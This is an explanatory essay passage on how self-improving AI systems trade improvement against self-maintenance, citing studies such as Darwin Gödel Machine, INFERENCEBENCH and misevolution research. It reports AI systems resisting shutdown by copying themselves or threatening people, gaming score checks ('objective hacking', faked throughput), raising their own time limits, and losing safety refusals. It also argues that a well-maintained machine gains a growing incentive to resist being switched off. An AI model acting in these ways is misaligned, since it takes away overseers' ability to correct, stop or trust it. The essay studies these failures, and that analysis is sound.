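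Few precautions keep reducing risk at that rate. If p(x) is 0.1/(1 + x), so that each unit cuts the risk by a smaller proportion than the one before, the best upkeep falls from nine units to 4.5 and the expected gain is about 303 points. On the exponential curve, the best upkeep falls to about 5.8 units if there is also a risk that no upkeep can remove, such as a 0.1 per cent chance each day that an earthquake destroys the building. Without the earthquake risk, discounting future points by a factor of 0.99 a day lowers the best upkeep on that curve to 3.9 units, and a factor of 0.9 lowers it to 1.9.

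### A machine occupied with its own survival

The machine that spends nine units on upkeep has no goal except improvement, and it has made no mistake. But an observer would see it spend nine-tenths of its effort on staying alive, the opposite of the neglect that the original argument predicts.

Whether this is a problem depends on what counts as failure. If p(x) includes the chance that an operator switches the machine off, the machine has the same reason to prevent that as to prevent a flat battery, and the reason grows stronger the better it maintains itself. Suppose it could reduce its daily chance of being switched off by a thousandth of a percentage point. A machine that neglects its upkeep can expect 100 more points, so the reduction is worth 0.001 points to it. The well-maintained machine can expect 81,031 more points, so the same reduction is worth about 0.8 points, or most of a day's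 improvement.

Builders could leave authorised shutdown out of p(x), so that resisting it would use up effort and gain nothing. This is easy to write in a formula but harder to arrange in a machine that estimates its own risks from experience, because many precautions, such as a lock on the server room, keep out operators as well as intruders.

The builders may also not want this result. A company that hoped for rapid progress would get one point a day for two centuries. It could give the machine a moderate discount factor, which would speed up the work and give the machine less to protect, but would also make a breakdown more likely.

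### What an hour of thinking costs

Working out the best amount of upkeep also uses some of the same limited resources. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this problem in the late 1980s as metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) explains that they treat a computation as an action that may change what an agent knows and so improve its next decision. The value of a computation is the improvement the agent expects from it, minus the value of the time and energy it uses.

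Suppose a machine can install one of two upgrades. Upgrade A is certain to gain 10 points. Upgrade B is equally likely to gain 16 points or nothing, so it gains 8 on average. Without testing, the machine should choose A. An hour of testing would show which result B gives. The machine could then install B if it gains 16 points and A otherwise, for an average of 13, which is 3 more than it would get without the test. If the machine could gain 2 points by spending that hour on other work, it should run the test. If it could gain 4, it should install A without testing. If B were certain to gain between 7 and 9 points, even a short test would be a waste of time, because A would be the better choice whatever the result.

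Whether an hour-long test is worth running depends partly on the machine's condition. If the battery is low and the test adds a 1 per cent risk of running flat, a machine with 800 points of expected improvement ahead of it must count an expected loss of 8 points against the test, so it should recharge first. A machine that counted only processor time would ignore this risk and run the test.

Calculating these prices also uses resources, and so does deciding how carefully to calculate them. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent can reach the optimum at one level only by using a great deal of resources at the level above. An agent that manages its thinking perfectly may therefore do worse than one that doesn't manage it at all, since the second may find the same answer with fewer resources. Some management can still be better than either extreme.

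One solution is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better on average in its environment. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the idea to several researchers in the mid-1980s and credits Russell and Wefald with a way to work out parts of the metareasoning in advance. By this standard, a crude rule such as "recharge at twenty per cent" may be better than an exact calculation, for example if the calculation takes half a unit of effort a day and saves only a third of a unit.

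An agent could also learn from experience which computations are worth running. *Learning to select computations* (2017) reports a proof of concept in which this came close to the best possible results, though it describes the general problem as unsolved. Trial and error works when a mistake wastes an hour, but it is much less suited to upkeep, where the most informative mistakes may destroy the machine before it can learn from them.

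### Rewrites that have to earn back their time

In the 1990s the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to self-modification. Their success-story algorithm records the time and the total reward so far whenever a system changes its own way of learning. It periodically calculates the average reward per hour since each change still in force. If these averages don't rise from the oldest change to the newest, the algorithm undoes the latest changes until they do. The algorithm counts all time, so the hours the system spends looking for a change and testing it count against that change.

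Suppose a machine earns 4 points an hour for its first 100 hours, then makes a change that raises this to 5. At hour 200 it starts on another change, which takes 10 hours to install, during which it earns nothing, and then raises its earnings to 5.5 points an hour. If the algorithm checks at hour 250, the machine has earned 220 points in the 50 hours since the latest change began, or 4.4 an hour. Since the earlier change it has averaged 4.8, so the algorithm throws out the latest change, even though it raised the hourly earnings. If the check comes at hour 350, the average is 5.13 since the latest change began and 5.08 since the earlier one, so the change stays.

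The algorithm takes into account the time self-improvement uses, but only after that time has passed, and it ignores any danger that hasn't yet done harm. If the ten-unit machine drops its upkeep, it earns 10 points a day instead of 8, and the algorithm would count this as a success. On average the machine breaks down ten days later, and nothing is left running to undo the change.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a later design, a computer whose initial software contains formal axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. One part of the software, the proof searcher, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it immediately would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

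If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources. The axioms account for the resources used by every hardware instruction and physical action, so the machine must weigh the search's benefits against the resources it uses. If the machine can prove that the resources needed for more searching are worth more than the gain, it can delete its own means of improvement.

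A Gödel machine's standard utility is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of its life, and Schmidhuber notes that this takes account of actions that extend that life. If the machine knew the ten-unit machine's odds, it could therefore prove that dropping its upkeep would be a mistake. He also mentions other possible goals, such as a higher reward per time interval. With that goal, the days lost to a breakdown might not count.

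The protection depends on what the axioms cover. One of Schmidhuber's examples of a hardware axiom describes a pointer that moves to the next instruction on every cycle unless the program makes it jump. Axioms at this level can describe a processor completely and still omit the battery. The machine could then correctly prove from its axioms that a rewrite that leaves out charging is an improvement.

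The demand for proof can also preserve flaws. A machine with limited resources can't benefit from a change unless it can prove the change useful with the time and storage it has. If its original software never makes backups, it goes without them until it proves they are worth making. That proof would rely on failure rates, which come from measurements of worn parts and past accidents, and turning these measurements into strong enough axioms may be the hardest part.

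### Robots that have to feed themselves

Robot builders faced the conflict between work and upkeep long before anyone could build a machine that redesigned itself. In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot called the fungus-eater, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet called Taros and lives on fungus. Everything it does, including thinking, uses energy, and it dies if its store of fungus runs out. Toda wanted psychologists to study complete creatures like this instead of testing memory or perception separately in a laboratory.

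*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes Toda's design and its weaknesses in detail. Toda treated ore as valuable in itself and fungus as valuable only because eating it lets the robot collect more ore. But he put no upper limit on the store of fungus, so the robot could gather all the fungus on the planet before it picked up any ore, and its only decision would be when to stop eating. He also valued a kilogram of ore tomorrow as much as a kilogram today, so the robot had no reason to hurry and could put off its job, as the railway scheduler did.

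Rolf Pfeifer later built on Toda's idea and dealt with the delay by threatening the robot with unemployment if it collected ore too slowly. He named his robots "New Fungus Eaters" and used them to study emotion (Pfeifer, 1994, *The "Fungus Eater Approach" to Emotion*). Wawerla describes one simulated version that went for ore if its energy level was higher than its rate of ore collection, and for fungus otherwise.

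*Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) treats the life of a robot that supplies its own energy as a repeated cycle of working, looking for fuel and refuelling. Wawerla explains that a robot that ends every cycle with slightly less energy than it started with will eventually run out, even if no single cycle looks dangerous.

To choose what to do, McFarland and Spier's robot multiplied each need by the strength of the signal that it could meet that need now. Suppose its need to work is 30 and the signal for work is 0.8, which gives 24. Its need for energy is 90, but the charger is far away and the signal is only 0.2, which gives 18, so the robot works. If it can't detect the charger, the signal is zero and so is the product. The robot would then never look for the charger, however empty its battery. McFarland and Spier solved this by giving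 every resource a small background signal, which represents the assumption that the resource exists somewhere. With a background signal of 0.3, the need for energy scores 27, which is more than the 24 for work, so the robot goes to look for the charger.

Wawerla's own work shows that a robot may be right to let its battery run out. He simulated an office robot that took about 85 seconds to travel between its charger and its work, and he discounted its reward every second. When the discount factor was below 0.9979, the robot did best to work until its battery was empty and never return to the charger. At that factor, a reward loses half its value in about five and a half minutes. Wawerla suggests that a rescue mission might justify such haste. With a factor of 0.9997, the robot did best to keep returning to the charger but leave after about 20 minutes, roughly a quarter of the time a full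 charge would take, because the extra energy was not worth the delay to its work.

These robots didn't redesign themselves. *AutoFac The Perpetual Robot Machine* (2021) comes closer. It proposes an automatic factory that would design, build and refine robots for years, dividing limited resources between keeping itself running and meeting the goals its owners set.

### Three ways to divide the budget

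Builders who don't trust a machine to work out the best division of effort between improvement and upkeep can build one into it. They could subtract a penalty for the risk of failure from the machine's daily score, which makes the score a weighted sum. They could also reserve part of the budget for upkeep, or give upkeep strict priority, so that improvement gets only what upkeep can't use. With ten units of effort and the exponential failure curve, a machine that scores each day separately would act as follows.

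| Rule | Units on upkeep | Expected lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with failure costing 100 points | 2.3 | 770 points |
| Weighted sum, with failure costing 81,031 points | 9 | 81,031 points |
| Reserve of two units | 2 | 591 points |
| Strict priority for upkeep | 10 | 0 points |

With the right weight, the weighted sum gives the best possible result even though the machine looks only one day ahead. The penalty of 81,031 points equals what the machine would lose by failing, so applying it in proportion to the risk of failure has the same effect as foresight. But builders have to know the value of the machine's future to set the weight. If they use the 100 points that a neglectful machine can expect, the machine does a quarter of the right amount of upkeep.

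Self-improvement also makes any fixed weight go out of date. If the machine becomes so much better at improving itself that each unit of effort gains 100 points instead of one, and the penalty stays the same, upkeep falls from nine units to 4.4. Once a unit gains about 8,100 points, the machine does no upkeep. It therefore takes more risk as it has more to lose. The builders can tie the weight to the machine's future prospects, but then somebody has to keep forecasting them. Homeostasis partly avoids this problem, because no amount of skill can make up for a flat battery, but it does so by limiting the value of skill.

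A fixed reserve stays the same size however rewarding improvement becomes, but the size needed changes from day to day. Two units may be plenty in a quiet week but far too little when an intruder attacks. A reserve large enough for the worst day wastes effort on all the others. Wawerla found this with a simulated robot that had to visit a series of work sites. One version always kept enough charge to return from the most distant site. On a route with five sites, it went to the charger after every stop and took 6,955 seconds. A version that adjusted its reserve to the next stop took 5,742 seconds, and one that compared how quickly it would gain energy from each choice took 4,544, close to the best possible time of 4,446. On routes with 1,000 sites, the last method did 55 per cent better on average than the fixed reserve.

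A machine that rewrites its own code could also get round a reserve by changing what counts as upkeep. For example, it might label a faster planner a security patch because the planner fixes one small fault. This could happen without any deception if the machine kept whichever labels led to the highest score.

Giving upkeep strict priority fails because upkeep is never finished. There is always another backup to make or another log to check, and each reduces the risk slightly. The machine in the table spends all ten units on staying alive and lasts about 600 years without improving. Builders can prevent this by giving upkeep priority only until the machine meets a set standard, such as a full battery and a backup less than a day old, but meeting the standard can still take too much time. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter, describes a can-collecting robot that stays at its charger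 for so long that the cans pile up faster than it can ever clear them. The chapter calls this an "irrecoverable deficit" and says the robot is not self-sufficient, even though its battery is full.

### Shares too small to be useful

Dividing a budget can also leave every part with too little to achieve anything. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this in an AI agent that improved through changes to its written instructions, while its small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed the same. They divided the instructions into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and its rules for checking its work and deciding when to stop. An automatic process rewrote each part, tested the new wording on practice tasks and kept it only if it did well enough.

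Nguyen and colleagues first gave each part 16 of the 64 trial runs in the budget. The agent then attempted 134 new household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. It succeeded in 65.7 per cent of them, compared with 64.2 per cent for an agent with no added instructions. Rewriting all the instructions as a single text, using all 64 runs, also gave 64.2 per cent.

Changing only the rules for checking and stopping raised the success rate to 76.1 per cent in just 32 runs. The useful rules were mundane, such as not repeating an action that had done nothing and opening a closed container before taking something out of it. None of the other three parts made a significant difference by itself.

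The even split failed because accepting a change took a fixed number of runs, about 16, which was each part's whole share. To compare an old version with a new one, the process ran each three times, and it needed about ten more runs to confirm a promising version. It accepted no changes in any of the four parts, so the final instructions were identical to the blank ones at the start, and the difference between 65.7 and 64.2 per cent must be noise.

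Upkeep often requires a fixed amount of effort of this kind. Suppose a backup takes three units of effort, half a backup is useless, and a complete one cuts the ten-unit machine's daily risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A machine that applies the upkeep rule one unit at a time finds that the first unit doesn't reduce the risk, so it spends nothing on the backup and can expect 100 points. If it compared whole plans, it would make the backup and could expect 700. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013) says that the value of a computation should ideally rise smoothly with the resources it gets, but that this is often hard to achieve.

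The size of the gain in ALFWorld is uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues devoted all 64 runs to the checking rules, twice as many as before, the success rate was 72.4 per cent, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant. In a separate test with a budget of 120 runs, the agent without instructions scored 67.2 per cent, three points higher than before, although nothing about it had changed. The checking rules still helped most in that test, but not significantly. In a simulated online shop, they made no clear difference even with the full budget. The explanation for why splitting the budget failed is better supported than the size of the gain, because it is based on a count of accepted changes. None of the four parts accepted a change with 16 runs each, three did with 32, and all four did with 60.

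Nguyen and colleagues recommend finding the most valuable part with a test that uses few resources, then concentrating the budget there. This is sensible for instructions, where a neglected part adds nothing to the score, but it would be dangerous for upkeep, since a machine that put its whole budget into backups would still run out of power.

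## What existing AI systems have neglected

Today's self-improving systems work mostly by trial and error. A model edits the code, instructions or training of an AI system, a test scores the result, and the process keeps the versions that score better. None of the systems below is known to want improvement for its own sake, so none tests the whole argument. But some have damaged themselves, their work or their equipment while their scores went up. The cause may be choice or blindness, as defined earlier, or a bad measure, meaning a score that rewards the damage.

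### A score is not a goal

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a working relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run code. Each round has five steps:

1. The process picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
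2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming problems, and more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the process discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

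The fifth step is a form of upkeep that the agents don't have to do themselves. An agent that loses the ability to edit code can't repair itself, but the archive still holds its ancestors. Suppose one rewrite in 20 destroyed that ability. A single machine that rewrote itself 80 times would have less than a 2 per cent chance of keeping it, while the same number of rewrites in the archive would produce about four agents without it. No agent could rewrite the archive or the rules for choosing parents, so none could remove this protection.

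The process selects agents by their score, but the agents needn't care about it, just as a breeder can get faster dogs by keeping the fastest from every litter, whether or not the dogs want to be fast. The language model that did the rewriting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout and received ordinary programming tasks, such as letting the editing tool change part of a file instead of the whole file. A loop that also retrained the model might change what it values, but Zhang and colleagues leave such retraining for later work.

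Other designs change different parts of the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists Gödel Agent, which modifies its own program, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools while it works on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. A version that scores well but produces broken successors should do badly on this measure. The search therefore takes later generations into account without requiring any individual agent to plan ahead.

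### Two language models with more than one need

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether language models can look after several things at once. It put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini into four simulations made only of text and numbers. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step the model received the rules, its past actions and all the rewards so far, and replied with one or two numbers. The rewards were listed separately for each need, so the model could identify which need was poorly met.

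The first simulation is about a renewable resource. If the stock is P and the model harvests h, the next stock is

min[20, (P − h + 1)^1.1].

With a full stock of 20, a model can take 5 units at every step forever, but if it takes 6 each time, the stock shrinks. If it takes everything each time, it gets only one unit a step from then on, so leaving some of the stock to regrow is a kind of upkeep. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run it let the stock fill up and then took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 every time.

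The second simulation has a single need with a target level. Random changes lower the level by about one unit per step on average. The model can raise the level but can't reduce it, so when the level is too high, the model has to wait for it to fall. Both models mostly managed this.

The third simulation has two such needs, each with a target of 100, and both models sometimes failed badly. Every unit the model added earned a point, but a level more than 10 away from its target cost ten points for every unit of the gap. In the fourth simulation, the model divides up to ten units a step between two stocks. Each extra unit earns less as a stock grows, and there is a penalty for letting the stocks become unequal. These are some of the failures:

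| Model and simulation | What the model did | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two needs | Chose sensibly for 41 steps, then kept adding to one need | That need was 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two needs | From step 31, added to one need in portions that grew by five at a time | That need was 10,978 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two needs | Waited while an excess fell from 48 to 31, then started adding again | That need was 131 above its target |
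| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two stocks | Gave everything to the first stock from step 11 | The stocks were 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, two stocks, with a hint to balance them | Gave everything to the second stock from step 6 | The stocks were 125 and 1,105 |

These choices scored poorly. At step 99 of the second run in the table, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to a need that was already more than 10,000 units too high. It earned 325 points, against a penalty of more than 100,000. In the run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last ten units added to the first stock earned less than one point, and they would have earned about six in the second. By then the penalty for the imbalance was 460 points a step.

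A bad measure can't explain this, because the action that earned the most reward was also the one the experimenters wanted. It doesn't look like neglect by choice either, since any sensible way of totalling the rewards favoured stopping. It is closest to an unusual kind of blindness, in which the model received the warning at every step but the warning no longer affected its answer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations without choosing between them. The model may copy its recent actions instead of responding to the state of the simulation, or fall back on a habit of maximising. It may also have learned in training to add different rewards together as if more of one could always make up for less of another.

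The second run fits the copying explanation best. The portions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320, 325. This looks more like a model continuing a sequence than one maximizing the amount, which could have requested a huge portion at once.

In both of the worst runs, the other need stayed close to its target, so the harm came mainly from too much of one thing. In some other runs, the model failed to correct a need that had drifted from its target, and in one run this happened with both needs.

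Pihlakas and Kuriakose labelled the patterns in the logs by hand and published examples instead of failure rates, so we can't tell from their results how common such failures are. Both models are small and date from 2024. The models also couldn't die in the simulations, because every run continued to step 100 however badly the model did. A model that let a need collapse lost points but could keep acting, so the experiments can't show whether the prospect of dying would have changed its behaviour.

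### Newer models and a score without a limit

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of newer models, comes closer to an unbounded objective. It gives an AI agent two hours and one powerful graphics processor to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible. The score is the server's speed relative to a plain baseline, with no upper limit. The server must still work at the end, give answers nearly as accurate as the baseline's, and pass an inspection for cheating. A run that fails any of these checks scores 1, as if the agent had done nothing.

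The 15 agent configurations included versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their 180 runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every check | 117 |
| Failed or didn't finish the accuracy check | 34 |
| Ended without a usable server | 18 |
| Failed the inspection for cheating | 11 |

Many agents built a better server during their run than the one they ended with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a speedup of 3.89 with its final servers, but would have averaged 7.77 if each run had ended with the best server it had tested. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 4.22 and 6.81.

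Suppose an agent has a server with a speedup of 7, and a late change has a one in four chance of breaking it. If a broken server scores 1, the change raises the expected score only if success would bring the speedup above 9, because ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 7. An agent that first saves the working configuration and leaves enough time to restore it avoids this risk.

Stricter instructions helped some agents a great deal. In a second version of the test, agents were instructed to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7 then passed 11 of its 12 runs, up from 5, and its average speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly, from 10 passes to 11. The 15 minutes are a fixed reserve for upkeep, but the other instructions changed too, so the test can't show how much the reserve contributed.

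More time didn't help in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight. This small difference could be chance, since there were three runs per task. But *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes part of the decline to more failed and invalid runs, as agents had more time to try to raise the score and overwrite working configurations.

In the 18 runs without a usable server, the agents mostly seem to have failed to protect what they had. There is little sign that they calculated the risk and accepted it, so it's closer to the truth to say they overlooked it. The measure wasn't at fault, because a broken server got the lowest useful score. The cheating runs were different, because the speed score could reward cheating. In one, the agent interfered with the measurement and its server reported producing 118 million tokens, or pieces of words, per second. This earned a high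 speed score until the inspection caught it.

The agents broke their work, but an agent can keep giving commands after its server crashes. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether agents make backups than of whether they value their own survival. It does show that models much newer than those in BioBlue can lose a working system while trying to improve it.

### When the measure rewards the damage

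Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automatic loops that rewrote the instructions of AI agents, mostly ones that checked contracts. One model proposed changes, another often judged the results, and the loop kept changes that raised the score. In one case, the loop removed a working part of the agent.

The trouble began with the labels. Human reviewers had marked contracts for rule violations, and a program turned their comments into labels. When the program couldn't find a particular piece of text in a record, it labelled the contract as free of violations, even if the reviewer had described one. A contract without some compulsory tax clauses therefore got the label "compliant". The agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge compared this answer with the false label and counted it as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from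 the agent's instructions to correct the supposed error. This raised the agent's score but made the agent worse at checking contracts.

The judge correctly applied the label it received, and the optimiser worked as designed. The fault was clearly in the measure. A more intelligent optimiser with the same information might have deleted the rules sooner. It would have needed another source of information, such as the reviewer's original comment, to discover the fault.

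In an earlier prototype, the optimiser broke the judge by replacing its whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge was supposed to rate software from 1 to 5, matching experts' ratings as closely as possible. With the placeholder, it produced text without any ratings, so the testing program filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the judge's real ratings had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the empty guide as the best version. Only a human check revealed the problem.

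Wahi recommends fixed checks that no model can overrule. Such checks stopped or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds. Six of these had passed a model's review and then lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Rerunning the tests catches such damage, but not the loss of the tax rules, because the false label made that change look like progress.

The checks use most of the resources. In one run with a hundred test cases, the models used roughly 15,000 tokens to propose and review a change and 45 million to test the agent. A loop can therefore put nearly everything into checking, much like the machine that put nine of its ten units into upkeep. Even with this much checking, the loop goes wrong if it checks against something false.

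Wahi's evidence comes from one family of models on private systems others can't inspect, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But the sequence of events matters more here than the numbers, and it doesn't depend on a large sample. The rules of the loop show why the false label led to the deletion.

A similar problem appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine. With very long inputs, its language model sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues changed the score to try to get the machine to fix this. Real tools left special markers in the record, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool's output. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitation and up to one more for using real tools throughout, for a perfect score of 2.

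One agent scored 1.67 and had partly solved the problem. Another agent satisfied the scoring check without solving it, which Zhang and colleagues call "objective hacking". They had hidden the checking code from the agents because hacking happened more often when the agents could see it. A check like this relies on the model copying markers into its invented results, so it can't detect those results if the system prints no markers. Such a system would resemble the machine that disconnects its battery gauge while the reading is good. The process keeps whatever scores well, so it can select a version that games the check even if no agent set out to do so.

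### A script that relaunched itself and a controller that strained its machine

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early example of a system that damaged its own run. The program proposes ideas for machine-learning research, tests them and writes up the results as papers. Its developers told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) that it once added a command that made its script start itself again. Each new copy did the same until the script crashed. In another run, the experiments exceeded the two hours allowed for each set, and the program tried to extend the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster.

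In the first incident, the program seems not to have foreseen the crash. A script that starts itself endlessly doesn't help any experiment, and the developers' account gives no sign that the program expected the crash and accepted it. In the second, the program weakened a protection against runaway processes in order to finish its task. The time limit was only an obstacle to that task, and the program's scoring didn't require it to respect the limit.

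The clearest case of an AI system failing to account for damage to equipment comes from nuclear fusion. Researchers at DeepMind trained a controller to keep hot plasma stable in a reactor, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled in an interview that the controller did this with magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to use this method again because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

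The controller had no information about mechanical strain, so it couldn't weigh the damage against the reward. Training it for longer on the same reward wouldn't have supplied that information. The team removed its control over those coils and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain. The fix didn't require a weaker drive to improve or a longer horizon, but it did depend on people who knew the reactor recognising the danger in time.

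Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often. In most cases, the people who built the systems told the story themselves.

### Agents that lose their caution as they improve

In 2025 researchers began to measure how self-improvement affects properties it isn't meant to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improved by retraining their models, building up memories, making tools or reorganising their work. They call it "misevolution" when such changes lead to unwanted or harmful results.

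One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent programming tasks and then learn by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on material the models had generated themselves. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that it declined gradually. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might have seen nothing alarming.

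Another agent, SEAgent, learns to use a computer by practising the parts of tasks where it recently failed. Before this training it recognised and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information. Afterwards it was better at its work but no longer avoided these sites. This is probably the closest any of these systems has come to the neglect of threats in the original argument.

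Shao and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of an earlier ability during later training. If the practice tasks contained no phishing sites, training wouldn't have rewarded the agent for avoiding them and could have overwritten the habit without any penalty. On that explanation, the agent stopped recognizing the danger rather than deciding that the risk was worth taking. A machine can therefore start with a good understanding of the dangers around it and lose that understanding by improving on a measure that leaves them out.

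An agent can change in this way even if its underlying model stays the same. One coding agent, built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code.

| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

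The strategies came from ordinary programming, and nobody had trained the model to accept harmful requests. This comparison doesn't establish whether the strategies' content made the difference or whether a longer prompt of another kind would have had the same effect. Obeying a harmful request also doesn't endanger the agent itself. The result still matters for upkeep because it shows that a loop can weaken something its builders care about as a side effect.

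Tools also endangered the agents. When agents made and reused tools, the tools had possible security flaws in more than 76 per cent of cases. When agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. A malicious tool can give an outsider access to the agent's data, so installing one is a failure of self-protection. But these figures don't show that the agents had become more careless, because they may never have been able to recognise such tools. In that case, self-improvement only gave an old weakness more chances to do harm.

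Memory can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. In one test, a medical agent had records of getting good feedback for reassuring patients. It then told a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The cause was again a bad measure, since the agent used feedback as a stand-in for the patient's health. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took similar shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of 40 test cases, though GPT-5 did so least often. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so the percentage is not an estimate for everyday use.

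The Darwin Gödel Machine tested in every round whether agents could still edit code, and discarded those that couldn't. A self-improvement loop could partly remedy neglect by testing in the same way for avoiding phishing, refusing harmful requests or making backups. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to what such a loop measures, though their hallucination experiment shows that an agent can game the added measure too. The household-task agent is a more encouraging case. Its most useful instructions were about checking its own work, and these precautions raised its main score, so they needed no separate test.

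### Models that tried to stay on

In other tests, researchers staged situations where someone planned to switch off or replace a model, and some models tried to prevent it, which is the reverse of what the neglect argument predicts. In some tests, a model interfered with a script that was about to shut it down. In others, models tried to copy themselves to another computer or threatened the person responsible.

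The models in these tests usually had a task to finish, so their behaviour may fit Russell's argument about the coffee robot. It could also come from training that rewarded them for finishing tasks despite obstacles, or from continuing a story in which machines resist their owners. The results can change a great deal with the wording of the instructions. Merely recording the behaviour can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that a model values its survival for its own sake.

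Dharna and colleagues leave most staged demonstrations of manipulation and coercion out of their collection because they were looking for behaviour that appeared while researchers were studying something else. A staged test can show that a model can resist shutdown, but it gives little evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary work, where nobody has scripted a threat.

These tests also make the danger easy to notice, because the model reads that someone intends to shut it down, often in the same text that describes its task. Nobody announces upkeep problems such as a battery running down or a disk filling up. The same model could therefore resist an operator and forget to save its work. *The AI Scientist* came close to doing both when it tried to extend the time limit on its experiments in one run and crashed its own script in another.

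A model might resist shutdown and still forget to make backups, so evidence about one behaviour doesn't show how it would handle the other. A test closer to the original argument would give a model a long task of improving itself on a machine with a slowly emptying battery, a charger and a gauge it could read at any time, but no reminder to check the gauge. If the battery ran flat, researchers could see from the records whether the model had read the gauge and carried on anyway, or had never looked.
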